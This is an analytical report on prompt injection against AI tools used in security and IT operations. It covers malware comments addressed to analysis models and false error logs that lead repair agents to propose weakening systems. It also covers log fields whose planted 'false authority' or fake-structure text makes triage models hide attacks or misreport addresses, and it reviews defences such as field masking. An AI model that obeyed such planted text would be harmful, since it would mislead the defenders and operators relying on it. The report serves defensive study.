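The Talos survey is the best available evidence of how common these messages are. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. *Making sure the checks get printed*, a colleague's summary (Cadieux, 2026), repeats the figure but omits the word "best", which makes the average technique look more effective than the original wording suggests.

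Defenders can't ignore planted text that misleads a tool 35% of the time, even though attackers can't rely on it. If a tool examined a file three times and the runs were independent, all three would be wrong about 4% of the time. But the runs would share the same planted text and perhaps the same model, so their errors would tend to coincide and the real figure would be higher. The 35% comes from test runs and doesn't measure how often such text has hidden malware from a working security team.

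Some malware authors are putting in more effort. Cadieux describes "template spraying", which targets specific language models, presumably by imitating the formats they use. One of the four families, MANTLEMAZE, also exploits flawed drivers to switch off security software from inside the operating system, so its author evidently didn't expect a message to the model to be enough.

The 84 samples are almost certainly an undercount. According to *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), Talos's software finds candidates by searching existing records about files, such as extracted text and notes on their behaviour, and never downloads the files themselves. One of its filters looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. This filter could miss a comment like GuardBreaker's, which contains a request for a weapon but no mention of an analyst or a scanner. Skynet, Hades and macOS.Gaslight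 also appeared during the survey period but are not among the four families.

Even allowing for this, such malware seems to be rare on real computers. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples that involved AI in some way, of which only 12 (3%) had turned up on customers' computers running the company's protection software. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. The sample includes fake AI apps and code written by a model, so the 3% is only a rough guide to malware that addresses an analyst's model. Hades and GuardBreaker show that at least some attackers have moved beyond demonstrations.

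### Escalation and other evidence

BugsToday recommends that a tool escalate a file when the model refuses, and never count the refusal as a clean verdict. This is easy to build, since the program only has to accept the three outcomes and treat anything else as a missing verdict. It would probably remove most of what an attacker could gain from Hades-style comments or false error messages. It would not help when a model confidently answers "clean", which is what Skynet's author asked for.

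For that, a tool needs evidence that the planted text can't influence. Socket lists methods that still work on the Hades file, including rules that search for known patterns, programs that undo the code's disguise, and monitoring of what the code does. In Markovic's article, Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's AI work, adds reputation systems, sandboxes (isolated computers on which analysts run suspicious files) and human experts. He argues that some of these may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. ESET sells such defenses, but the six Python packages support his point, because the upload record alone gave defenders a strong reason for suspicion.

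Other layers can fail too. The static engines missed macOS.Gaslight entirely, and a language model that had not been misled might have recognized it as malware. As with unconfirmed threat reports, the model should be able to raise an alarm but not cancel one from another layer. This produces more false alarms, which will burden a busy team.

The planted text can also help defenders detect the malware. Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect it because it must be in plain text to reach the model, though "always" may be too strong. Cadieux advises teams to flag commands addressed to analysis systems. A search for such commands would have found FRUITSHELL's comment but perhaps not GuardBreaker's, and an attacker can write about any forbidden subject in any language. The search will also flag some harmless files, such as security researchers' articles that quote these messages, so a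 match justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a file is malicious.

SentinelLABS goes further and advises tool makers to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. For scripts, a tool could search the comments for suspicious text, then remove the comments before the model sees the code. This would have removed the messages in FRUITSHELL, Hades and GuardBreaker without losing any code that runs. It would not have worked on Skynet or macOS.Gaslight, because their messages are inside the program itself, where a tool can't easily tell them from text that the malware uses.

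## False error records that lead repair agents to weaken a system

Malware authors write text to keep a model from noticing an attack, but outsiders can also try to trick a model that repairs computer systems into making an attack possible. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025; expanded version at USENIX Security 2026) reports tests in which repair agents proposed the attacker's harmful change 90% of the time. The paper also presents a defence that stopped every attack, but it depends on a condition that security work often doesn't meet.

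### What a repair agent does

When a website stops working, engineers search its telemetry for the cause and apply a fix. AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, gives some of this work to software, such as an AI agent. An alert, a user's ticket or a timer starts the agent. The agent can request logs, measurements such as processor load, and traces, which record a request's path through the parts of an application. After several steps, it names a cause and proposes a remedy. Depending on the setup, an engineer, another program or the agent itself applies the remedy.

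Repair agents read many of the same logs as security tools, though they are not security tools in the narrow sense. Their mistakes can be worse than a triage model wrongly closing an alert, because they may change the system. In the CyberWire interview *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini said that such agents have administrator-level privileges and can install software or change how a network routes its traffic.

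### Getting a false cause into the log

The attacker in the study has no account on the target system and doesn't know which model the agent uses. The attack needs only a public website or other interface, and a log that records some of what visitors send.

Most systems have such a log. The council's web server logged the library volunteer's failed requests, and a social network may log attempts to follow a user who doesn't exist. These logs include the rejected text because it may help engineers find a fault, so an outsider can write in the log by deliberately submitting input that the system will reject.

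The attacker first finds out what software the public site runs, which ordinary scanning tools can often reveal. They then choose a change that would weaken the system. In a short text, they give a false cause for the errors they are about to create, such as an incompatible version of the web server, and recommend the harmful change as the remedy. They send many faulty requests with this text in different fields, because they can't see which fields the application logs.

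The same requests usually set off an alert, since a sudden rise in errors looks like a fault. Most intruders try to avoid alerts, but this one needs an alert to start the agent. The errors are also real, so the agent finds the symptoms that the planted text falsely explains.

Pasquini and colleagues automated the process with AIOpsDoom, a tool that maps a site's public functions and then alters the requests it finds. In one example, 120 requests to a test social network left 29 records containing the planted text.

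They tried three harmful remedies. Each one leaves the attacker with a further step to take:

| Harmful remedy | What changes | What the attacker could do next |
|---|---|---|
| New software source | The system accepts packages from a source that the attacker controls | Supply malicious software as an ordinary upgrade |
| Downgrade | A service goes back to a version with a known flaw | Exploit the flaw |
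| Weaker configuration | For example, checks between services lose their encryption | Read or alter that traffic, if the attacker can reach it |

The new software source is probably the most dangerous, because it can let the attacker's code run during the repair. The weaker configuration may be of little use to an outsider who cannot intercept the traffic.

### Adversarial reward-hacking

In this study, the agent still tries to repair the fault, and the planted text gives it an easy answer. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. It differs from Skynet's message, which was meant to give the model a new task.

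Reward hacking normally means that an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In the interview, Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the dust it collects. It could earn a high reward by dropping dust and collecting it again, which would leave the floor dirty. The designers left that shortcut open by accident. In the adversarial version, an attacker creates the shortcut by supplying a ready-made cause and remedy, which the agent can accept instead of working through a large amount of telemetry.

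The name is a bit misleading because the agent receives no reward while it works on a fault. The experiments also don't separate eagerness to finish from trust in the logs. The agent may just believe a false statement, as Park and colleagues' agents did when they read false write-ups. The attack would be expected to work in either case, but the fixes might differ. Training an agent to investigate longer would help against eagerness but perhaps not against trust.

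In one trial, a GPT-4o agent spent four steps on measurements before it opened the web server's log and found the planted text. It then accepted the cause and remedy that the attacker had written there. The mistake is not absurd, because some genuine error messages do suggest fixes, but a log entry that recommends a repair should still look odd.

The agent also looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in its explanation. Such details could make the report more convincing to an engineer who has to approve the change. Pasquini and colleagues consider this a serious concern, but they did not test whether engineers would approve the proposals.

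### The 180 trials

The researchers used two agents from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for repair agents. ReAct alternates between writing out its reasoning and using tools. Flash also supervises the workflow and draws on lessons from past failures. Each agent ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 that are now well behind the best. The target was one of three test applications: a social network, an online shop selling astronomy equipment, and a hotel booking service.

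Three harmful remedies brought the total to 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. The researchers ran each combination five times, for 180 trials, and reset the application before every run. More than 100 errors in a minute triggered the alert. The agent then had up to 35 steps to submit an answer, and a trial without an answer counted as a failed attack.

A trial counted as a success for the attacker if another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged that the agent's remedy matched the planted one. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes, though a sample that small could miss an error rate of 10%. They did not then break into the weakened systems. The 90% is therefore the rate of harmful proposals, and the rate of successful intrusions would be lower if engineers rejected some proposals or if some of the later exploits failed.

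The failures in the last column of this table come from multiplying out the published percentages:

| Setting | Trials | Attack success rate | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 96% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 84% | 14 |
| ReAct | 90 | 91% | 8 |
| Flash | 90 | 89% | 10 |
| Social network | 60 | 97% | 2 |
| Astronomy shop | 60 | 92% | 5 |
| Hotel booking | 60 | 82% | 11 |
| Downgrade | 60 | 93% | 4 |
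| New software source | 60 | 88% | 7 |
| Weaker configuration | 60 | 88% | 7 |

The choice of agent made almost no difference. The downgrade worked slightly better than the other remedies, perhaps because engineers often go back to an older version after a bad update.

None of the applications had a real fault, so the agent had no competing technical cause to find. The right answer in every trial was that someone was sending bad requests. During a real outage, the agent might find the true cause and ignore the planted one. However, an attacker doesn't need to wait for an outage, so the trials probably match how an intruder would carry out the attack.

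The attack could succeed without an alert. When the researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1, the hardest agent to fool, on a schedule and without telling it about any incident, the attack worked in 11 of 15 trials. In the 2025 version of the paper, a similar attack that caused a burst of failed logins worked in all ten trials on the social network.

### Differences between the applications

The hotel application was the hardest target because it recorded very little of what an outsider sent. The attacker's text could reach only the application's traces, as part of a web address. Web addresses replace spaces and many punctuation marks with codes, which badly garbled the text, and the agent often ignored it.

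The astronomy shop had a different advantage. Much of its telemetry included no text from outsiders, so the agent was less likely to open a record with the planted text. Four of the five unsuccessful attacks on the shop failed because the planted text never reached the agent.

Pasquini and colleagues also calculated the ratio of planted records to requests, which was about 75% for the social network, 22% for the hotel and 5.5% for the shop. The attack still worked better on the shop than on the hotel, so a few readable records seem to help an attacker more than many garbled ones. Reducing the number of fields that outsiders can write to might therefore achieve little if one remaining field still produced readable records.

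The published failure counts differ slightly. A 90% success rate in 180 trials means 18 failures, and every group in the table above adds up to 18. But the paper's breakdown of why attacks failed covers 20 runs: two on the social network, five on the shop and 13 on the hotel application. The hotel application accounts for the extra two, since its 82% success rate in 60 trials implies 11 failures.

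The main results probably include 11 unsuccessful runs, not 13. The 2025 version lists every combination for two of the applications, and the hotel's successes there add up to 49 of 60. But the 13 doesn't look like a misprint, because the percentages in the breakdown fit 13 runs exactly. Pasquini and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the true number were 13, the hotel's success rate would fall to 78% and the overall rate to 89%, but the conclusions wouldn't change.

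The paper concludes that more advanced models are safer because GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o. The 2025 version suggests that this depends on the application. On the social network, GPT-4.1 proposed the harmful remedy in 28 of 30 trials and GPT-4o in all 30. On the hotel application, the figures were 21 and 28. GPT-4.1 was therefore better at rejecting garbled text but hardly better at rejecting a clear, plausible lie.

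### Ten overrides that never worked

The researchers repeated the attack with ten standard prompt injections collected from public sources. Each began with a command for the model to ignore its instructions, play a role or make an exception, followed by the harmful remedy. They ran each one three times against the easiest target, the ReAct agent with GPT-4o on the social network, with the model's external safeguards turned off.

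None of the 30 runs succeeded. According to the 2025 version, the false causes and remedies had worked in all 15 trials in the same setting. The true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of these runs, ignored it in 42.9% and ran out of steps in 3.6%. These percentages fit 28 runs rather than 30, another small discrepancy. In some runs the agent also recommended countermeasures, such as limiting how many requests one address can send, so a crude override may help the defender. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which concerns logs that change a model's verdict, also found direct overrides ineffective.

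Prompt injection detectors didn't help much against the subtler texts. Pasquini and colleagues ran three of them on every line the agent received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all the planted texts, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm.

The researchers give two explanations. First, the planted text doesn't try to change the agent's task, so it lacks what the detectors look for. Second, the detectors were trained mainly on ordinary prose rather than logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) provides evidence for the second. Microsoft's detector caught one of 32 planted texts inside cloud logs and Google's caught none, but both caught the same texts without the log format. A detector trained on logs might therefore do better, at least until attackers adapted to it.

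### Later models and real companies

Shah's test, from April 2026, also gives some idea of how later models behave. It ran eight models as agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, using 32 planted texts with five runs each. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran. The table shows how often each model issued the planted command word for word, and how often it issued any command that Shah classed as dangerous. The last column comes from a separate condition in which the prompt told the agent not to carry out fixes.

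| Model | Planted command issued | Any dangerous command, planted text | Any dangerous command, harmless records | Planted command issued when told not to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
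| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model matters a lot. GPT-4o's 52.5% is much lower than its 96% in the earlier study, but the tests differed. Shah required an exact command instead of a matching proposal, and did not tailor the texts to a system the attacker had scanned. Some of the texts were also obvious. GPT-4o resisted one obvious override in all five runs but followed a text citing an invented company procedure in all five.

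Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of runs with planted text and in none with harmless records, so the text seems to have influenced it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the values in the second and third columns are close, which suggests that many of its dangerous commands had nothing to do with the attack. Recognising an attack didn't always keep a model from acting on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the obviously malicious part of a planted command and then issued the rest.

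Telling the agent not to carry out fixes worked very well for every model except Llama. But this column counts only commands, and an agent that obeyed might still have recommended the harmful change in its report. Pasquini and colleagues would have counted that recommendation as a success for the attacker.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a diagnosis agent whose built-in tools can open tickets and support cases but can't otherwise change a customer's systems. This is safer than just instructing the agent not to make changes, because planted text can't give the agent a tool it lacks. A person may still follow the agent's bad advice, though. AWS also makes customers responsible for connecting only trusted data sources, which is hard to do with a public website's error log.

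False error reports have already worked outside the laboratory. In June 2026, Tenet Security disclosed an attack on programming assistants, described in The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, in which a developer asks the assistant to fix a reported error and the assistant runs the attacker's code. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's harmless test code. The assistants acted with the developers' own permissions, and the attack needed no later break-in. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026), a security vendor's demonstration, used a false record to take control of the underlying computer through an agent that had broad permissions and needed no approval.

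### How AIOpsShield removes the text

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, doesn't try to decide whether a text is malicious. It removes everything that outsiders wrote before the agent reads the telemetry. Most of the work happens before the agent goes into service:

1. The defender runs AIOpsDoom's own mapping and request tools on the application, with a unique harmless marker in place of an attack text. The defender can add any public functions that the tools missed.
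2. AIOpsShield searches all the logs, measurements and traces for the marker, including encoded versions of it. Any field that contains the marker is one in which an outsider can write.
3. For each kind of record with such a field, a language model writes a template, a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the parts that vary. Software tests the template on several versions of the record with random text in place of the marker, and sends it back to the model if it fails. For strictly structured records, ordinary software can derive the template.
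4. The template gives each field a label, such as "username", and marks the outsiders' fields as untrusted.

When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the untrusted fields with neutral names such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still link fifty records to the same user. Engineers keep the original logs.

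The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel and 132 for the shop. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

That perfect score is a little less impressive than it sounds because the defence found the untrusted fields with the same tools that the attack used to fill them. The attack would probably have missed any field that the defence missed. A better test would use an attacker who had different tools and knew about the defence. The result still shows that removing the text works when the templates cover it, which is more than the three detectors achieved.

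If the agent's report mentions "User#12", AIOpsShield can restore the original text for an engineer. Pasquini and colleagues warn against doing this when another agent will read the report, because that agent would then receive the planted text.

### Three conditions for masking

AIOpsShield relies on known log formats, complete coverage and outsiders' text that the agent doesn't need.

An application's developers can usually list its log formats, but the defender would have to repeat the setup if a software update added new ones. Some records also have no regular structure for a template to capture. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking the templates by hand.

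AIOpsShield changes only the records that match a template, so a record in an unknown format reaches the agent unchanged, and an attacker may need only one missed field. The tool could withhold every unknown record, but new kinds of errors are often the ones a repair agent most needs to see. The researchers think defenders have the advantage here because they know their own system better than an outsider does. That seems reasonable for software a company wrote itself, but less so for a large collection of purchased products.

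To test whether agents need the outsiders' text, Pasquini and colleagues ran the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, with no attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. This is encouraging, but the test was narrow because every task involved either a wrong network port or a missing database user, which have little to do with what visitors type. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time even without the defence, so those tasks couldn't reveal any harm from it.

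*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this kind of masking blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. That is fair for the faults tested, but it would be risky to assume the same for faults caused by a visitor's input. If an application crashes whenever a name contains an apostrophe, an agent that sees only "User#12" instead of the name lacks the main clue.

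### When the outsider's text is the evidence

Security work has this problem all the time. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to transfer readily to agents in security operations centres, which they did not test. The defence would transfer less well. After masking, a line from the library volunteer's link checker would look something like this:

> 203.0.113.7 - - [02/Dec/2026:09:14:31 +0000] "GET **Path#31** HTTP/1.1" 404 196 "-" "**UserAgent#8**"

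A triage model could still count forty different missing pages, all requested within a minute by one program at one address. But it couldn't tell whether the program was requesting old council minutes or forgotten password files, so it couldn't distinguish a harmless alert from a serious one.

Masking the unchecked User-Agent removes little useful evidence. The path is much stronger evidence, since an intruder who wants a certain file has to request it by name. But the path can also carry a planted message, as it did in the hotel application, so a tool can't safely leave it unmasked.

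Masking removes even more useful information in other tasks. In an SQL injection, the visitor's text is the attack, so masking would delete it. A suspicious email or malware sample consists almost entirely of the attacker's material, so masking would leave almost nothing to analyse. Masking works better for attacks that appear as a pattern of events. For example, a model can recognise someone trying many passwords on one account without knowing the account's real name.

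Average scores could also hide the damage. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents investigate intrusions when some logs are missing. When the agents had only the logs from individual computers, the share of the intruder's actions that they supported with evidence fell by 1.6 percentage points. Yet they failed to give enough evidence for 35.5% of the actions they had previously supported, even though the remaining logs still contained that evidence. The test removed logs rather than masking fields, but it suggests that security teams should compare individual cases as well as totals before and after masking.

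A team could recover some of the lost evidence with an ordinary program that reads the hidden field and passes the model only a fixed label, such as "known password file" or "contains database commands", so the model would never receive the attacker's wording. But the program could label only patterns that someone had already listed, and many teams want a language model because it can interpret requests that match none of them.

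## Log entries that talk the model out of an alert

A triage model often has to read the web address that an outsider requested, because the address may be the only sign of an attack. An intruder can therefore put a false explanation for the attack in the address itself. Suppose that someone tries to break into a town council's website by adding a database command to a page's address. The server logs the whole address, including anything the intruder writes after the command. If the intruder adds a note saying that the request is part of an approved security test, the model receives that note in the same log entry as the command.

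*Poisoning the Watchtower* points out that an intruder can easily get text into the logs because defenders record hostile traffic by design, whereas someone who wants to mislead a search assistant has to get text onto a page that the assistant will visit. Even a rejected request can put text there, as with the repair agents, and SC Media describes another attack that planted its text in the logs this way.

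### Three summaries with a false address

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (September 2025) describes tests in which Tom Neaves, a consultant at the security company, gave log entries to three unnamed language models and asked for summaries. One entry was an ordinary web request whose User-Agent field contained an instruction to replace the visitor's address with a different one and not mention the change. The summary gave the false address. The attack also worked when the instruction was in the requested path, which anyone can type into a browser, and in the username of a failed login to another server.

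The planted text made the model misreport the address, which is one of the more trustworthy parts of the record because the server supplies it. The summaries also left out the planted text, so a reader would have had no obvious reason to check them. An analyst who opened the original log would have seen both the real address and the instruction to change it.

The last test used Windows' record of a failed login. Documentation that Neaves found online gave a 20-character limit for usernames, which leaves little room for an instruction. Neaves tried 120 characters in the username and 120 in the domain, the field for the network an account belongs to, and Windows recorded all 240. When both fields held planted text, the model reported that the failed login came from a payroll workstation and advised the analyst to check that machine's address for signs of compromise. An intruder could use this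 to send analysts to the wrong computer.

These tests show that the attack can work but not how often it does. Neaves published one response for each planted text, and the models' instructions included no warning that a log might contain hostile text.

### Microsoft's response and Google's repair

LevelBlue withheld the details of the Windows test until January 2026 while it was in contact with Microsoft. Neaves had reported the long name fields in Windows, not a fault in one of Microsoft's AI products. Microsoft decided not to service the issue immediately, and the only reason Neaves reports in LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* is that it fell below the threshold in Microsoft's public "bug bar", a scale for rating how serious a flaw is.

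Microsoft's criteria for issuing a Windows security update are that a flaw violates a security boundary or security feature and that it is severe enough. If a flaw fails either criterion, Microsoft normally considers it for a later version instead. Neaves does not say which criterion this flaw failed, but a long username could easily fail the first. The login failed, Windows recorded what the visitor typed, and nobody gained access to anything. The harm occurs in the program that summarises the log, which another company may have made.

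The result might have been similar if Neaves had reported a false summary in an AI product. On Microsoft's separate scale for AI flaws, prompt injection gets the top rating if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions without a click from that user. A false summary by itself doesn't let an attacker do either.

Microsoft's decision seems reasonable for Windows, since shorter name fields would not have stopped the attacks through web requests. But it leaves the problem to whoever builds the summary tool.

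Google did change a product after a similar report. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how text in a User-Agent field could make Google's log assistant show a customer a phishing link. The customer would have seen the planted text only after opening a panel of additional details. Google paid Tenable a bounty and, by March 2025, had stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. The change makes phishing harder, but planted text could presumably still make a summary inaccurate.

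### Four kinds of planted text

*Poisoning the Watchtower*, published in May 2026, measured how often such text works. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 200 synthetic logs per condition. Of these, 120 were malicious, recording activity such as password guessing, database attacks and attempts to run commands. They planted text in one randomly chosen field of each malicious log, using only fields that an outsider can write to. They assumed the attacker knew that a language model would read the log at some point but didn't know the model's instructions.

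They tried four kinds of text:

- **Plain override:** an order to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry harmless.
- **False authority:** a note that claims to come from the security team and says that the activity is approved.
- **Imitated structure:** a fake marker for the end of the log, followed by what looks like a finished verdict.
- **Disguised override:** an order with a prefix that makes it look like encoded data.

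The model had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. It was given either a simple prompt or one of three defences. The first defence put labels around each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the labels and the warning, dropped the filter, and restricted the output to a fixed form, such as a choice among three verdicts.

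The table shows how often the two most effective kinds of text worked. A label counted as a success if it was "benign", and a recommendation counted if it advised doing nothing or not escalating. Pasquini and colleagues tested harmful repairs instead.

| Task | Planted text | Simple prompt | Labelled fields | Phrase filter | Fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
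| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

With 120 malicious logs per condition, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

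Plain overrides changed no labels under any of the four prompts, but they distorted up to 15% of summaries. Disguised overrides never worked on any task. This result is weak evidence about real encoding, because the researchers only put a prefix in front of ordinary words.

The model labelled none of the malicious logs containing overrides as benign, so its ordinary errors probably can't explain the 68% for false authority. This is only a rough control, because an obvious override may itself make a log look suspicious.

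Across all tasks and all kinds of text, fixed output lowered the average success rate the most, from 26.6% with the simple prompt to 11.8%. But half of the results in that average are for overrides, which an attacker would soon stop using. For the two kinds of text in the table, fixed output lowered the average from 50.5% to 23.5%, about the same as the phrase filter's 22.5%. Fixed output was also worse than labelled fields alone at stopping false authority from changing a label, and results from other studies conflict on how much fixed formats help.

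The study also included a simulated analyst whose errors followed earlier published results. The simulation predicted that plain overrides would hide 92% of malicious logs from a classifier with the simple prompt, but the real model missed none. Attack success rates can go out of date quickly, including those in the table.

### Why summaries did worse than labels

Planted text that imitated the structure of the input changed 17% of labels but distorted 96% of summaries. A label is a single choice, and a clear sign of an attack may be enough to settle it. A summary involves many choices about which details to include and how certain to sound, and planted text can affect any of them. The researchers think the model often treated the fake marker as a real boundary in the input. It could then report the verdict after the marker as if the analysis were already finished.

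The scoring explains a little of the gap. A summary counted as distorted if it left out the attack or described it too mildly, while a label counted only if it was "benign". But the model chose a milder label short of "benign" in fewer than 8% of cases in every labelling condition, so counting those cases would raise the 17% to at most about 25%.

None of the summaries in the 96% condition counted as giving an explicit benign label. The paper concludes that a monitor looking only for such labels would miss nearly all the successful attacks on summaries. That seems right, but in the paper's own example the model used similar wording, describing a database attack as routine traffic that had been "classified as benign". A search for the word "benign" would have caught that summary, so the paper's count must use a narrower definition, perhaps a formal verdict. The search would still miss summaries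 that omit the attack, and it would flag many correct summaries of harmless events.

A better monitor could compare the summary with the alert. If a detection rule reported a database attack and the summary doesn't mention one, an ordinary program can send the case to an analyst. The researchers also suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict. The program would then have to check who could have written those fields, since the model could also cite a field containing a note falsely attributed to the security team.

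Asking a person to read the model's explanation may not help much. Microsoft (2026) warns that a manipulated summary can omit important details and still look trustworthy, even when the analyst has done nothing unsafe. In *The Weight of Evidence*, Microsoft researcher Wilson built a triage agent and altered one piece of evidence per trial. A single field under the attacker's control could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent. Wilson advises teams to measure wrongly closed alerts first because nobody sees them, whereas a wrongly escalated alert at least reaches an analyst.

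### Results on newer models

*Poisoning the Watchtower* tests one small model that was already old in 2026, and the test logs contain none of the cut-off or reformatted text common in real logs. The attacker also never got to see the model's response and try again. A newer model might resist these attacks better, but a persistent attacker might succeed more often than the table suggests.

The most recent evidence, from November 2026, is fairly reassuring. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compared the same cases with and without planted text, which separates the text's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes. The text caused flash-lite to close one case and Gemini 4 to close none. But the test used fixed texts, such as orders to classify an event as benign or to ignore earlier instructions, and a fake tool call. The orders resemble the overrides that had failed to change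 GPT-4o-mini's labels. The result doesn't show whether a believable claim of authority would still work.

Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a security researcher's blog post from April 2026, suggests that such claims still worked on smaller models that a team can run on its own computers. Of the nine models in its final comparison, eight followed all four messages that claimed authority or politely asked for a favour. The ninth, Qwen 3.5 9B, followed three, and it flagged four of the test's eight planted texts as attacks, more than any other model. This was one person's informal test with very few texts, so the exact scores don't mean much.

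The blog also reports that several models described an attack correctly but gave it the lowest severity. One described a request as an attempt to steal a password file, then rated it informational with 95% confidence. This error would be easier to catch because a program could flag the contradiction between the description and the rating, though it would not catch a summary that left the attack out.

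### From a log field to the model's input

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much higher success rate. The study tested three models in production use on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across the models, and up to 88.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 26.6% in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. Besides hiding activity, the attacks tried to create false alarms, leak information or take control of the model's output.

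Karanjai and colleagues also split planted text across several log entries, and this succeeded 76.4% of the time. A filter that checks each entry separately may find only harmless fragments, but a triage model that receives the entries together can combine them into an instruction. An intruder could spread the instruction across the User-Agent fields of forty requests, a few words in each, as long as the tool put enough of them in the same prompt.

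Filtering the input, strengthening the model's instructions and checking its output together reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. That implies a starting rate of about 87.5%, so the 8.4% may describe one of the more vulnerable models rather than the average.

Like a planted document, planted log text has to reach the model before it can mislead it. A real logging system may cut off long fields, change punctuation or discard some fields altogether, and the triage tool may then pass only some of the remaining entries to the model. The chance of a successful attack is therefore a product:

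P(success) = P(text survives logging) × P(text reaches the model, if it survives) × P(model is misled, if the text reaches it)

If the three chances were 60%, 50% and 68%, for example, the attack would succeed about 20% of the time. A study that puts the text directly in the model's input measures only the third of these.

In *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the fields written by outsiders that survive entry into a company's log system. Seymour then tested whether text in each field reached the agents that use the logs and changed what they did. Some everyday log fields can carry planted text all the way to an agent, which may then miss an attack, investigate the wrong thing, fail to reach any conclusion, or make a tool call chosen by the attacker. Seymour separates the realistic effects from the theoretical ones, which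 testing isolated prompts can't do.

The attack also depends on whether the tool retrieves the planted entry. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a summary tool with five small open models. The planted text was meant to make the summary list an attacker's email address as a contact for the investigation, and it succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs. The success rate was 60.4% with one planted entry in a collection of ten logs, but zero with one in 100 because the tool never retrieved the entry.

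Retrieval was only part of the explanation. With one planted entry among 50 logs, the tool retrieved it every time, but none of the models followed it, perhaps because the other text diluted its effect. A large collection is still not a reliable defence, because analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious entries, which are likely to include the intruder's.

### From a success rate to missed alerts

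Suppose that a tool receives *N* alerts about real attacks. It misses a share *b* of them without any help from an attacker, and planted text hides a share *s* of the rest. The expected number of missed alerts is then:

missed = *N* × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *s*]

For *b*, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* gives a discouraging estimate. Its researchers replayed a company's telemetry through a working log system, and every triage method they compared missed at least 40.4% of attack-related alerts. Their own improved design came afterwards. For *s*, the 33% rate for false authority with fixed output is a reasonable example. With 100 real attack alerts and *b* rounded to 40%, the tool would miss:

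100 × [0.40 + 0.60 × 0.33] ≈ 60

Planted text would account for 20 of those misses and ordinary errors for 40. The two rates come from different models and tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a team testing only for planted text could overlook most of the misses.

The expected number doesn't show whether an intruder would escape notice. Suppose that a break-in sets off five alerts, each with a 68% chance of being hidden, and that one alert reaching an analyst is enough to expose it. The tool would hide 3.4 of the five on average. The chance of hiding all five depends on how the results are related:

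| How the five results are related | Average number hidden | Chance that all five are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Each is independent of the others | 3.4 | 15% |
| All succeed or all fail | 3.4 | 68% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. The errors would tend to coincide, as with repeated scans of one malware file, because the same model judges all the alerts and they may contain the same planted text. Wrongly closing one alert can also affect later verdicts, as in the ticket example. But an analyst who catches one wrongly closed alert may reopen the rest.

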